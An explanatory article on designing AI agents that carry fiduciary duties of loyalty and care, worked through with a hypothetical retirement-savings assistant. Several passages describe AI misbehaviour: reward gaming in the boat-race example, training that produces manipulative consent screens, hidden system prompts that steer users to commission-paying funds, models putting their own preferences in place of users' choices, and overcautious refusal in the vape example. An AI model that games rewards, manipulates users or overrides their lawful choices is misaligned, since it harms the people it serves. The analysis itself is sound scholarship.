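# Fiduciary AI: designing AI agents with duties of loyalty and care

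## What fiduciary duties are and why they are applied to AI

A fiduciary is a person or organisation that the law requires to act with loyalty and care for someone who relies on it, called the principal or beneficiary. Examples include trustees, lawyers, doctors, guardians and company directors. The word comes from the Latin *fiducia*, meaning trust, and rules of this kind go back to Hammurabi's Code. Fiduciary AI applies these duties to software. When a company that owes them uses an AI system to deal with its clients, the system has to behave in a way that keeps the company within the law.

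The term "fiduciary AI" comes from Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that appeared online in July 2023 and that autumn at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. The paper centers on a sequence of questions for people who design or audit such systems. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which systems the law should hold to fiduciary standards. They also warn that working through their questions cannot guarantee compliance because the field is so unsettled.

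Benthall and Shekman define Fiduciary AI as "an artificial intelligence that upholds fiduciary duties owed by its operator". The operator is the person or company that runs the system, and the operator, not the software, owes the duties. If an adviser's chatbot steers a client into a poor fund because the adviser earns a commission on it, the adviser is responsible for the breach, much as they would be if an employee had steered the client. They add that "AI" is a loose name for what the client sees on the screen, since engineers, designers, content moderators and product managers keep making decisions behind it.

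### Loyalty and care

When a mother leaves property in trust for her son and names a bank as trustee, the duty of loyalty requires the bank to manage the property in the son's interests, not its own or a third party's. In *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* (2013), Miller finds two rules at the core of this duty. One forbids the fiduciary to let its own interests conflict with the beneficiary's, so the bank may not buy the trust's house at a price it has set. The other forbids it to act under conflicting mandates, so the bank may not represent an outside buyer of the house. The son can consent to a conflict, but only once the bank has told him the material facts. Even then, the bank must act in good faith and deal fairly, as Sitkoff explains in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (2014).

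The remedies are unusually harsh. A fiduciary must hand over improper profits even if the beneficiary lost nothing, a rule that Frankel's dictionary entry *fiduciary duties* traces to the courts of equity. Sitkoff's economic explanation is that having to surrender the whole gain removes the temptation to profit improperly and gives the fiduciary a reason to disclose a deal beforehand and negotiate a share. Suppose the bank gains $50,000 from a deal that costs the trust $20,000. If it had to pay only for the loss, it would come out $30,000 ahead and would do the same again.

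The duty of care concerns competence. Courts compare the fiduciary's conduct with that of a reasonable or prudent person in like circumstances, and they hold a fiduciary with special skills to the standard of a prudent person who has those skills. A doctor who is wholly devoted to a patient but prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies has been loyal but careless. Some scholars doubt that care is a fiduciary duty, because many people who are not fiduciaries also owe it. Miller sets care aside and tries to justify only the duty of loyalty. Benthall and Shekman follow the usual American account, in which loyalty and care are both primary duties.

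### Two reasons for the duties

Legal scholars give two main explanations for why the law holds a trustee to a higher standard than a car seller. These explanations have different implications when the fiduciary's client is someone who clicks "I agree".

One explanation for fiduciary duties starts from entrustment. *Fiduciary Law* (Frankel, 1983) compares fiduciary relations with status relations and contracts. In a status relation, such as that of parent and child, one side controls most of what the other needs. In a contract, each side bargains for itself and has no general obligation to look after the other. A fiduciary relation mixes the two. The client freely chooses a fiduciary but then depends on them for a particular service, and the fiduciary can do the client serious harm even though the dependence is limited to that service. For example, a money manager relies on a physician for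 treatment, and the physician may rely on a money manager for investment advice.

Miller defines a relationship as fiduciary when one party exercises discretionary power over the significant practical interests of another. Inequality, dependence and vulnerability all follow from that power. The fiduciary's power also comes from someone else. A trustee who sells shares, for example, is using a legal capacity that came from the beneficiary or a benefactor, so the trustee may use it only for the beneficiary's ends. A fiduciary doesn't need superior expertise, since a lawyer owes loyalty even to a client who is a judge.

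In *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), the American law and economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel saw nothing special about fiduciary duties. They treated loyalty and care as ordinary contract terms that the parties had left unwritten. Someone who hires an expert knows the goal (a good return, a won lawsuit) but not the steps, so a detailed contract would be pointless. The expert promises loyalty and care instead, and a court later works out what the two would have agreed if bargaining had cost nothing.

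Sitkoff shows why other ways of controlling an expert who acts for a client fall short. Nobody can write instructions for every contingency, and removing the expert's discretion wastes the expertise. Monitoring is hard for a client who lacks the skill to judge the work. Results are an unreliable guide to effort, because a house may fail to sell through the estate agent's laziness or a slump in the market. Incentive pay helps only so far: an estate agent on a 5 per cent commission will not spend $100 of effort to raise the price by $1,000, because the agent's share of the increase is $50. Fiduciary duties instead let the expert act freely, with conduct reviewed afterwards and the threat of liability discouraging abuse or neglect.

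Miller thinks the contractual account is wrong because parents are fiduciaries of their children without any contract, the core of the duty of loyalty stays fixed whatever the parties expected, and a hypothetical bargain cannot bind people as a real one does. Sitkoff keeps the economic analysis but corrects Easterbrook and Fischel's legal claim that the parties to a trust can vary every rule in advance. In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed trustees' decisions even though the trust document barred any court from doing so. Sitkoff argues that some rules are mandatory because few well-informed principals would bargain such protection away and because third parties need to know what a "trust" is.

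This dispute matters in practice for AI services because, if loyalty were only a default term, an operator could remove it with a paragraph in the terms of use. Under both Miller's account and Sitkoff's, the operator could not do this. Benthall and Shekman present both justifications without choosing between them, but they hold that a principal's consent is not enough to discharge the duty.

### From broad duties to specific rules

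"Be loyal" and "be careful" are poor instructions for an engineer and not much better for a trustee. Courts and legislatures have therefore developed subsidiary duties, which specify what loyalty or care requires in situations that recur in a particular field. For example, a beneficiary who complains of missing accounts doesn't have to prove that prudence requires bookkeeping, because a rule already requires it. The broad duties still apply alongside these rules, so a fiduciary who gets around every specific rule can still lose under the general standard. In Sitkoff's account, this keeps the rules from becoming a map for evasion.

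The standard example is the prudent investor rule, which spells out the duty of care for trustees who invest. It grew out of the "prudent man" rule from *Harvard College v. Amory*, an 1830 Massachusetts case, which required trustees to consider an investment's probable income and the probable safety of the capital. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 brought the standard into line with modern portfolio theory, in which investors judge an investment by its effect on the risk and return of their whole portfolio. A current version, the Utah Legislature's *Standard of care* (2025), requires a trustee to use "reasonable care, skill, and caution" and evaluates each decision "in the context of the trust portfolio as a whole". Under that test, a volatile share fund that would be reckless as a trust's only holding can be prudent as a tenth of a diversified portfolio.

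Benthall and Shekman tabulate subsidiary duties for several fields. Three of their rows, slightly shortened, run as follows.

| Context | Loyalty | Care | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Incur only reasonable costs | Prudent investor rule; keep trust property separate | Account to beneficiaries; keep records |
| Investment advice | Best execution of instructions | Prudent investor rule | Keep books and records |
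| AI assistants (proposed) | No conflicts of interest; transparent objective functions | Indicate potential conflicts clearly; ask for user input adequately | |

The entries for AI assistants are suggestions from the academic literature, not law. They are also less detailed than the others, because courts have had almost two centuries of cases since *Amory* from which to learn what trustees get wrong.

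### Why AI systems fit the pattern

Most digital services rely on "notice and consent", in which the company publishes its terms and the user accepts them. Hardly anyone reads the terms. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue in *AI loyalty* that disclosing conflicts of interest more prominently would not solve the problem, because the disclosures either get buried in long agreements or become so common that people dismiss them on sight, as they do with European privacy notices.

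Machine learning makes the problem worse. Benthall and Shekman describe a system trained to maximise the total number of clicks on advertisements. Suppose it can vary the screen that asks for permission to use personal data. Some versions explain the request well, and many people refuse. Others hide the option to refuse, so more people accept, the advertisements become better targeted, and clicks go up. Training favours the layouts that produce more clicks, so the system ends up obtaining uninformed consent even though no designer set out to mislead anyone. A contract that the system helped to obtain in this way is weak evidence of what the user wanted.

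Instructions are incomplete too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the contract that guides a human agent with the reward function that guides a machine. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward R(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. A complete contract would correspond to a reward function that matches what the relevant people value for every pair (s, a). Designers cannot write one, for much the same reasons that lawyers cannot write complete contracts. They fail to foresee some situations, stop when more drafting costs too much, and cannot express some of what they care about in a form the system can learn from. For example, a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game circled the point-scoring targets and never finished the race.

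Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main illustration is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human porter whose contract also doesn't mention vases would walk around it, because courts, customs and reputations supply an implied term about breakages, and the porter can work out what that term would be. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment (making an AI system act as some party intends or as serves that party's interests) will need machines that can consult such outside norms. They do not propose giving the machine a fixed list of values, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The right action can depend on circumstances, and perhaps the robot should break the vase if the boxes hold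 urgent medical supplies.

They also borrow a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, strong rewards for the measurable part draw effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores teaches to the test. It may then be better to weaken or drop that reward than to strengthen it. The same applies to a human or automated adviser who is scored on sales but whose job is to give suitable advice.

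Later work extended the argument to large language models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a complete contract as one that specifies the correct reward for every possible pair of input and output, which are far too many to cover. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) proposes legal standards as a remedy, arguing that a standard can convey a vague goal that no list of instructions captures.

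Incompleteness alone does not justify fiduciary duties, because nearly all contracts are incomplete and most work without a duty of loyalty. The case for these duties also depends on entrustment, meaning that the user cannot judge the system's work and the operator may profit from the difference between what the user wants and what the system does. The operator of the click-maximising screen profits from that difference, whereas the vase was an honest omission. Timing is also a problem, because a court completes a contract after the event, but a designer has to choose the system's behaviour before it. Benthall and Shekman answer that subsidiary duties can guide the design in advance, while courts and regulators use the broad duties to judge the outcome.

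### Where the idea came from

The American law professor Jack Balkin argued in the 2010s that companies that collect personal data resemble doctors and lawyers, because people give them sensitive information and cannot see what happens to it. He called these companies "information fiduciaries". The idea remains controversial, partly because the companies also owe duties to their shareholders.

Aguirre and colleagues applied the duty of loyalty to the AI assistant itself rather than to the handling of data. They were concerned with products such as Siri and Alexa, which seem to work for the user but may favour the maker's own goods. A loyal assistant, as they define it, puts the user's interests first, avoids conflicts of interest where it can, and clearly discloses those it cannot avoid. They distinguished this from Balkin's scheme, which critics had faulted for leaving the advertising business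 intact. They argued that loyalty requires the company to earn its revenue from people's use of the assistant, through a subscription or the price of a phone, rather than from what the assistant recommends. They also suggested that a machine could be more loyal than a human professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. However, the machine's operator does have revenue to protect, and it decides what the machine optimises.

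The privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed a duty of loyalty for companies that hold personal data. They interpret loyalty as serving people's best interests rather than obeying their instructions, because users cannot understand how the systems they instruct work. Benthall and Shekman draw on all these proposals and add an account of how to engineer AI systems that meet fiduciary duties.

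### The six steps and an example

The procedure asks its questions in a fixed order, because the answers to the early ones constrain the later ones.

1. **Context:** In what field does the system operate, and what purposes, roles and norms does that field have?
2. **Identification:** Who are the principals, and do some take priority over others?
3. **Assessment:** How does the designer find out what is in their interests?
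4. **Aggregation:** If there are several principals, how does the designer combine their interests?
5. **Loyalty:** Does the system serve those interests, and does it respect the subsidiary duties of loyalty?
6. **Care:** What level of prudence does the context demand, and does the system meet it?

A hypothetical company offers an AI assistant that advises people on retirement savings. A saver tells it her age, income, debts and the year she hopes to retire, and it recommends how much to save and which funds to buy. The company, which is the deployer, licenses the underlying language model from a separate developer. It advertises the assistant as expert and trustworthy, and accepts that it owes its users loyalty and care. In *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), a case that Sitkoff discusses, a US appeals court imposed fiduciary duties on a human investment adviser who had presented himself as expert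 and trustworthy.

The company also takes a commission from the managers of some of the funds on its list, which it discloses late in its terms of use. Its engineers tune the assistant to get more of its recommendations accepted. A woman of 58 asks the assistant where to put $200,000. Two almost identical funds would suit her. One charges 0.2 per cent a year, and the other charges 1.2 per cent and pays the company a commission. She would probably accept either, so the tuning does not favour the cheaper one, and the more expensive one would cost her about $2,000 more in the first year.

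## Deciding whom the system serves and what is good for them

The first four steps of the procedure identify the principals and establish what counts as good for them, before anyone trains or tunes a model. The savers, sums and scores in the worked examples below are invented.

### Context: what the duty covers

A duty of loyalty is limited to certain matters. A lawyer, for example, owes a client loyalty in the client's case but has no duty to look after the client's diet. Benthall and Shekman therefore begin with the context, which they divide into purposes, roles and norms. They take these three parts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In her account, society consists of many spheres, such as medicine and banking, each with its own rules about who may tell what to whom. Each rule specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information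 is about, the type of information and the condition on which it is shared, such as confidentiality.

For the savings assistant, the purpose is an adequate income in retirement. The roles include the saver, the adviser, the fund managers and perhaps an employer that offers the assistant as a benefit. The norms include confidentiality, record-keeping and the prudent investor rule. If a saver mentions a heart condition, the assistant may use this fact to estimate how long her money has to last. If the company passed it to her employer, someone in a different role would have it for a different purpose, and a data-sharing clause in the terms of use would not make that appropriate.

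A company can define the context too narrowly or too widely. If it defines the context as "investing", the assistant may recommend a sound fund to a saver who owes $8,000 on a credit card at 22 per cent, although clearing the debt would save her $1,760 a year in interest. If it defines the context as "personal well-being", it takes on duties about her health and marriage that it cannot meet. A workable context is retirement saving and the debts, taxes and other assets that affect it. When a saver asks about divorce, the assistant can explain the effect on her pension and refer her to a lawyer for the rest.

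### Identification: who the principals are

Law and social context, not engineering, determine who the principals are. Benthall and Shekman observe that companies design most AI mainly for their own benefit, and that some alignment research assumes AI should be aligned with its operator.

The saver is the principal because only she hands over her money and personal details, relying on the advice. The employer is a customer if it pays the subscription, and the fund managers are suppliers. The employer's interests can oppose the saver's, because an employer that matches contributions pays an extra dollar for each extra dollar she saves. People who are not principals can still use the system. In Benthall and Shekman's example, a medical AI serves patients' best interests while offering hospital staff a separate interface that follows instructions more closely.

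A company can name the right principal in its documents and still build a system that serves someone else. Companies that deploy language models usually add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that secret instructions like these may conflict with the user's and so violate the duty of loyalty. If the savings company's prompt told the model to list commission-paying funds first, the assistant would in practice serve the fund managers. An auditor therefore needs to read the system prompt as well as the company's documents.

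### Obedience or best interests

A company can do whatever its ordinary users agree to in the terms, and its software then does what they click. Benthall and Shekman think a company owes more to its principals, the people it serves as a fiduciary, because it can influence what they consent to and their instructions are incomplete. They therefore think it must design its screens so that, as far as possible, people consent only to what is in their interests. For example, a saver who accepted a clause about commissions did not choose to pay $2,000 more a year for an almost identical fund.

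Lawyers interpret loyalty either as obedience, where the fiduciary follows the beneficiary's directions, or as serving best interests, where the fiduciary uses discretion for the beneficiary's good. Benthall and Shekman, following Richards and Hartzog, adopt the best-interests model. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident.

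Suppose share prices fall 20 per cent in a week and a saver types "sell everything". An obedient assistant sells at once. An assistant acting in her best interests first shows her what she would lose if prices recovered, and asks whether she needs the money soon. If she understands the choice and confirms, it should sell, because investment advisers also have a specific duty to carry out instructions well.

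Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured a drawback of discretion with simulated voters in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans, then gave four language models two tasks. As "delegates", the models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As "trustees", they estimated how much each outcome would benefit that person over the short and long term, and a formula weighted the estimates to produce a vote.

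Where experts largely agree, putting more weight on the long term generally moved votes towards the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from about 75 per cent of the profiles to nearly all of them. On contested policies, votes moved towards each model's default, the position it took when no voter was specified. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee. For Republican profiles, the match rate across the models rose from 19 to 62 per cent. Because the voters were fictional, nobody could check whether the trustee votes would have served them. Retirement advice carries the same risk. Advisers broadly agree that a saver shouldn't pay more for an identical fund, but whether she spends her money on travel or leaves it to her children is up to her, and a model told to pursue her "best interests" may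 substitute its own preference.

### The paternalism objection

Critics object that a fiduciary AI would overrule adults for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has standing to define a good life, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that conversational agents should meet fiduciary standards. It replies to this objection with the example of a user who wants tips on the best vape. An overly strict fiduciary would refuse because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson thinks the agent can still provide the information, and elsewhere suggests that it warn people about the risks of what they ask for. The agent would refuse only egregious requests, such as illegal or highly unethical ones. Erickson proposes deciding which harms an agent should prevent by considering whether the harm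 is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it falls on the user or on others. How to weigh these factors remains open.

The reply works well when the system only gives advice. A saver who wants to put her whole $200,000 into one cryptocurrency can hear the risks and then decide for herself. The reply is less helpful when the system also places the order, because the system must then buy the coins or refuse. Erickson's factors don't settle the case, because the loss could be severe but would fall mostly on her.

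The reply also does not address how the assistant can influence a saver without refusing her requests. The assistant decides which fund to list first and how many years its projections cover, and these choices can steer even a saver who never asks for anything risky. A reasonable rule is for the assistant to warn her clearly, ask her to confirm, and then follow any lawful instruction about her own money. For the choices she leaves to the assistant, the company still has to work out what her interests are.

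### Assessment: learning from behaviour

In the third step, the designer needs to identify only the principals' interests as savers. The evidence can come from what people do, what they say they want, how well their lives go, or what the law assumes a reasonable person in their position would want.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a person's goals from their behaviour. It starts from an equation for making decisions over time:

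V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + β E V(s′)]

*s* is the person's situation, such as her age and savings, and *a* is an action, such as saving $500 this month. The immediate reward is r(s, a), *s′* is the situation that follows, and E is the average over what might happen. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next period counts relative to this one. The value V of a situation is the best total she can get from the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best actions for a given *r*, while the inverse method infers *r* from observed actions, assuming they are the best ones.

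Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the reward *r* is zero everywhere, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. More realistically, a saver who keeps $40,000 in a current account may value instant access to it, or she may want a better return but hate filling in forms. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the methods, still describes the problem as "ill-posed". For a rational person, further observation can help. The company could offer her an account with the same access, higher interest and no forms, and see whether she moves the money.

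That remedy fails if she may be irrational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains behaviour using a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns R into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and for every possible R, some planner produces exactly that π. The $40,000 therefore fits both a woman who wants a comfortable old age but procrastinates and a woman who wants to be poor and acts competently to become so.

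Watching her for longer cannot show which of these explanations is right, since the result holds even for an observer who can predict everything she does. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way. The designer has to add assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make, and observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

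Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study someone who starts out making poor decisions and improves. They prove that some methods of inferring this person's preferences work, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their approach needs the person to improve with practice, which is a problem for decisions like retirement that most people make only once.

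Benthall and Shekman see more promise in having an expert deliberately teach the system. The savings company could ask licensed advisers to work through sample cases, although the system would then learn the advisers' view of what savers need.

### Assessment: asking, measuring and using legal standards

The company could also ask savers what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared asking people for their preferences with inferring them from past choices. In their experiment, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 per cent of their later choices from the earlier ones and 71 per cent from the instructions, against 65 per cent with no information about the person. When Claude wrote the instructions based on the earlier choices, accuracy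 was 73 per cent, so much of the difficulty lay in putting preferences into words. People were also bad at judging which method suited them. When one method worked better for them, 56 per cent picked it, which was not significantly better than chance.

The experiment tested how well the agents predicted choices, but those choices can be mistakes. Answers also depend on wording, because a "70 per cent chance that your money lasts" sounds better than the equivalent "30 per cent chance that it runs out".

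Even a sincere answer may cover only part of what matters. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models acting as financial advisers based their allocations mainly on clients' self-reported tolerance for risk. Suitability standards also require an adviser to consider capacity for risk, which depends on a client's resources, time horizon and need for cash. A 58-year-old woman who calls herself adventurous but will need the money at 62 is willing to take more risk than she can afford.

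Well-being measures avoid the assumption that people choose well. Researchers combine survey answers about mood and satisfaction with facts such as health and employment. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train language models for users' long-term well-being rather than mainly to please them in the next reply. These measures provide only a weak signal for a pension, because a fund's effect on a saver's life may take twenty years to appear, and many other things will have affected the saver's life by then. Benthall and Shekman recommend such measures only to complement other evidence.

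The law sometimes supplies its own standard. Under the prudent investor rule, a trustee can aim for a good return at a suitable risk without measuring anyone's happiness. Such a standard provides the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann show is necessary, and it comes from courts and legislatures instead of the company. But it can ignore differences between people, such as one saver's refusal to own tobacco shares.

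The legal standard works best as the savings assistant's starting point, covering costs, diversification and capacity for risk. The assistant should ask about matters on which sensible people differ, such as retirement age and bequests. It can also ask about a customer's behaviour, for example why they keep $40,000 in cash. The company should not treat a customer's acceptance of a recommendation as evidence that it was good, because the 58-year-old would probably accept the expensive fund too.

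### Who may choose the discount factor

Even a perfect reward function does not determine the discount factor β. Suppose a saver can have $100 now or $130 in a year, and count each dollar as one unit of reward. At β = 0.7 the later payment is worth $91 today, so she should take the $100. At β = 0.95 it is worth $123.50, so she should wait. The better choice changes at a β of about 0.77. The difference grows over longer periods. A dollar received in ten years is worth about 60 cents today at β = 0.95 but less than 3 cents at β = 0.7.

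Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary AI might learn a person's rewards assuming one level of patience (β), then advise her using the same rewards and a higher β. A human adviser does something similar when urging a client to think about the long term.

The best argument for this is that people's impatience is often inconsistent. Much behavioural research finds that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward *t* periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger *k* means more impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym membership and k = 1. Joining costs 1, exercising in the next period costs 16, and the benefit in the period after that is 30. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. When the time comes to exercise,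 exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

Only exponential discounting, with a constant β, rules out such reversals. Skalse and Abate also prove that, for people who discount in any other way, inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover enough about their rewards to identify the best course of action. A saver who resolves every January to contribute more and backs out every February shows the same kind of reversal. An adviser who holds her to the January plan sides with one of her preferences against another. A saver in poor health who consistently prefers to spend now has made no such error, and raising her β would replace her priorities.

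Advice from language models already reflects the models' own time preferences. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports models' answers to a standard questionnaire about choosing between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. The estimated discount rate, *k*, was 0.0016 per day for Claude and Gemini and 0.013 for a human comparison group. At those rates, $100 due in 30 days is equivalent to about $95 today for the models and $72 for the people.

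*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in actual recommendations. The researchers collected requests for financial advice from about 1,000 American adults, gave the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated people who followed its answers throughout their lives. The simulated people saved as if they cared more about next year than this one (β = 1.034). With the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, β was 1.032. One possible interpretation, according to the researchers, is that the advice is paternalistic, with high targets set because people tend to fall short of them.

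Someone who followed this cautious advice exactly would be worse off. More than 98 per cent of the recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4 per cent of assets. After a job loss, recommended spending fell by roughly half, about as much as income, even when the person had savings to draw on. A structured prompt that mentioned life-cycle planning and the user's best interest lowered β to 0.99. If a company never checks this, the model's training and the wording of the prompt will determine how patient its advice to savers is.

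Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the company may not decide by itself what is good for its existing users. In his example, a developer makes an assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users. The developer expects to lose engagement, and it announces the change and its reasons in advance. Lange considers this a breach of good faith even if the developer is right, because the users did not authorise the change. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but lets her ideology drive her decisions.

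Lange gives developers wide latitude in the original design, because users sign up for the system as it is. On this view, the savings company could launch with a discount factor of β = 0.95 but could not later raise it to 0.98 for everyone's good. This latitude is hard to reconcile with the principle that consent is not enough, since someone who has never heard of a discount factor doesn't authorise one by opening an account.

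The saver should choose, and she can do so without seeing β. The assistant could give a 58-year-old a choice between having $300 more a month to spend until she retires at 67 and having roughly $130 more a month afterwards, assuming a 4 per cent return and withdrawals of 4 per cent a year. It should ask again from time to time, because her health and plans may change.

### Aggregation: one decision for many savers

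The fourth step is to combine the interests of several principals. The assistant can usually skip it by advising each saver separately, but not when one decision covers everyone, such as choosing a default fund for savers who don't pick one.

A vote among savers can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that this is true of every non-dictatorial rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, provided that people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. A rule is dictatorial if one particular person's favourite among the options that can win always wins.

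Numerical scores don't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose two savers rate three possible default funds for how well each would serve them.

| Fund | First saver | Second saver | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Y is better than Z for both savers, so the company can drop Z. X and Y tie on the sum, but X is better for the first saver and Y for the second. If the second saver falsely reports 7 for Y, Y wins 13 to 12.

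Benthall and Shekman suggest reducing such manipulation by assessing people's interests separately from the step that combines them. They also discuss approval voting, in which each person accepts or rejects every option. If both savers accepted anything scoring at least 5, Y and Z would tie with two votes each, although both savers prefer Y to Z. The company could instead accept a partial ranking, which places Y above Z and leaves X and Y unranked relative to each other. This reflects the conflict between the savers, but the company still has to pick a fund.

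The choice between X and Y depends on how much weight each saver gets. If the first saver's score has weight *w* and the second's has weight 1 − *w*, X scores 2 + 8*w* and Y scores 6. X scores higher if *w* is above one half, and Y scores higher if it is below.

The duty of impartiality, which applies to trustees and company directors, limits the reasons for choosing a weight. The company may not favour X because X pays it a commission, or because the first saver has a larger account. But the duty does not require equal results. Directors, for example, may make decisions that affect classes of shareholders differently. Benthall and Shekman advise looking to the purpose of the relationship. A default fund is meant to give people who make no choice an adequate retirement income. That purpose favours Y, because X serves the second saver so badly. The company could still defend X if savers like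 the second usually switched out of the default and savers like the first never did.

Individual advice can also show favouritism. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests, and GPT-5.2 recommended a larger share of diversified equity funds to the men. The stated gender accounted for about a third of the gap between men's and women's recommendations, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. Stating a race made almost no difference. The savings company can run the same test on its assistant. If it finds a gap, it should either show that the gap serves the savers' own interests, for example because their life expectancies differ, or remove it.

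## Building in loyalty and care, and how this relates to alignment

Once the savings company knows whom its assistant serves and has estimated what is good for them, it can train the assistant to act on that estimate. Steps five and six of the procedure cover this.

### Loyalty: a general rule and specific ones

Benthall and Shekman base the fifth step on Hartzog and Richards's "loyalty two-step", which combines a general rule against conflicts of interest with specific rules for the field. The general rule forbids a design that conflicts with the principals' best interests and requires the designer to use the estimate of those interests in good faith.

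Suppose the savings company starts its own fund, which charges 0.9 per cent a year, while an equivalent fund from another firm charges 0.2 per cent. If both earn 5 per cent a year before fees, $100,000 would grow over 20 years to about $223,000 in the company's fund and $255,000 in the other. An assistant that steers a saver to the company's fund breaks the general rule.

Specific rules matter because most conflicts of interest are hard to spot. One such rule, data minimisation, allows a company to collect and keep personal data only when a legitimate purpose requires it. An assistant that gives savings advice needs to know a saver's age and debts, but not where she has been. Training would not produce this restraint by itself, because extra data often improves predictions slightly, so a reward for accuracy favours collecting more.

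The duty of disclosure requires the fiduciary to reveal relevant facts, especially about possible conflicts of interest, so that the principal can object. Benthall and Shekman suggest that this duty could also apply when an AI system detects that its objective does not cover the situation. If a saver says she will retire to Portugal and the assistant's objective ignores foreign taxes, the assistant should tell her that it does not account for them and ask for more information before it recommends anything.

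Under the duty of confidentiality, a fiduciary must not disclose information for its own benefit. For example, if a saver mentions an expected inheritance, the company is not allowed to sell her name to a mortgage broker. To build this rule into software, the designer has to model the company's interests as well as the saver's, because the rule depends on who gains from the disclosure.

### From interests to a training objective

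The estimate of the savers' interests becomes the proxy objective, the measurable goal on which engineers train the system. In reinforcement learning it serves as the reward. For two equivalent funds, the simplest reward is the saver's annual fee with a minus sign, which gives −900 for the company's fund and −200 for the other. The company might be tempted to add its own revenue with some weight *w*:

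score = −(saver's fee) + *w* × (company's revenue)

The company's fund now scores −900 + 900*w*, which beats −200 only if *w* is above about 0.78. At these fees, an assistant with *w* = 0.5 still recommends the cheaper fund. But if the company cut its fee to 0.25 per cent, its fund would score −250 + 125 = −125 and the assistant would recommend it, although it would cost the saver $50 a year more than the other fund. The no-conflict rule requires *w* to be zero.

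Some companies owe duties to several groups of people, and the law may put one group first. Benthall and Shekman give the example of a Delaware company that also works in the European Union as a data intermediary, a service that helps people exercise their rights over their data. Its directors owe duties to shareholders, but the company has to put the people whose data it handles ahead of them, because the penalties for failing those people would also hurt the shareholders. If the penalties are small, the directors have less of this reason to put those people first.

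For such cases they recommend lexicographic objectives, where the system compares options by the interests of the first class and considers the second class only to break ties. If savers ranked above shareholders, the system would choose the $200 fund over the $900 fund, however much revenue the company would lose.

Exact ties are rare, so engineers may treat small differences as ties. A tolerance of $50 a year would let the company take up to $50 a year from each saver, or up to $5 million a year from 100,000 savers. The company should set the tolerance by how precisely it can measure the savers' interests, without considering the revenue.

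### Care: what the designer has to know

A loyal assistant can still give bad advice because its designer did not know enough. The duty of care requires the fiduciary to be well informed before deciding and to prevent foreseeable harm. The standard depends on context. The prudent investor rule holds trustees to an expert's standard, while company directors get more latitude. Under the business judgment rule, a decision made in good faith is not a breach merely because it turned out badly, and anyone who sues must show bad faith or impropriety. If a company advertises its assistant as a retirement expert, the assistant should be held to a standard close to the trustee's.

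Benthall and Shekman illustrate negligence with Zmeta, an imaginary social media company that goes on trial after its service proves addictive and harmful. Its lawyers argue that the company relied on engagement in good faith because engagement shows what interests people. The court might apply a "prudent user rule", based on research into addiction and well-being, under which using engagement as a proxy for users' interests would be negligent even if the company was sincere. The savings company would face the same problem if it defended its tuning by saying that savers accept most of the recommendations.

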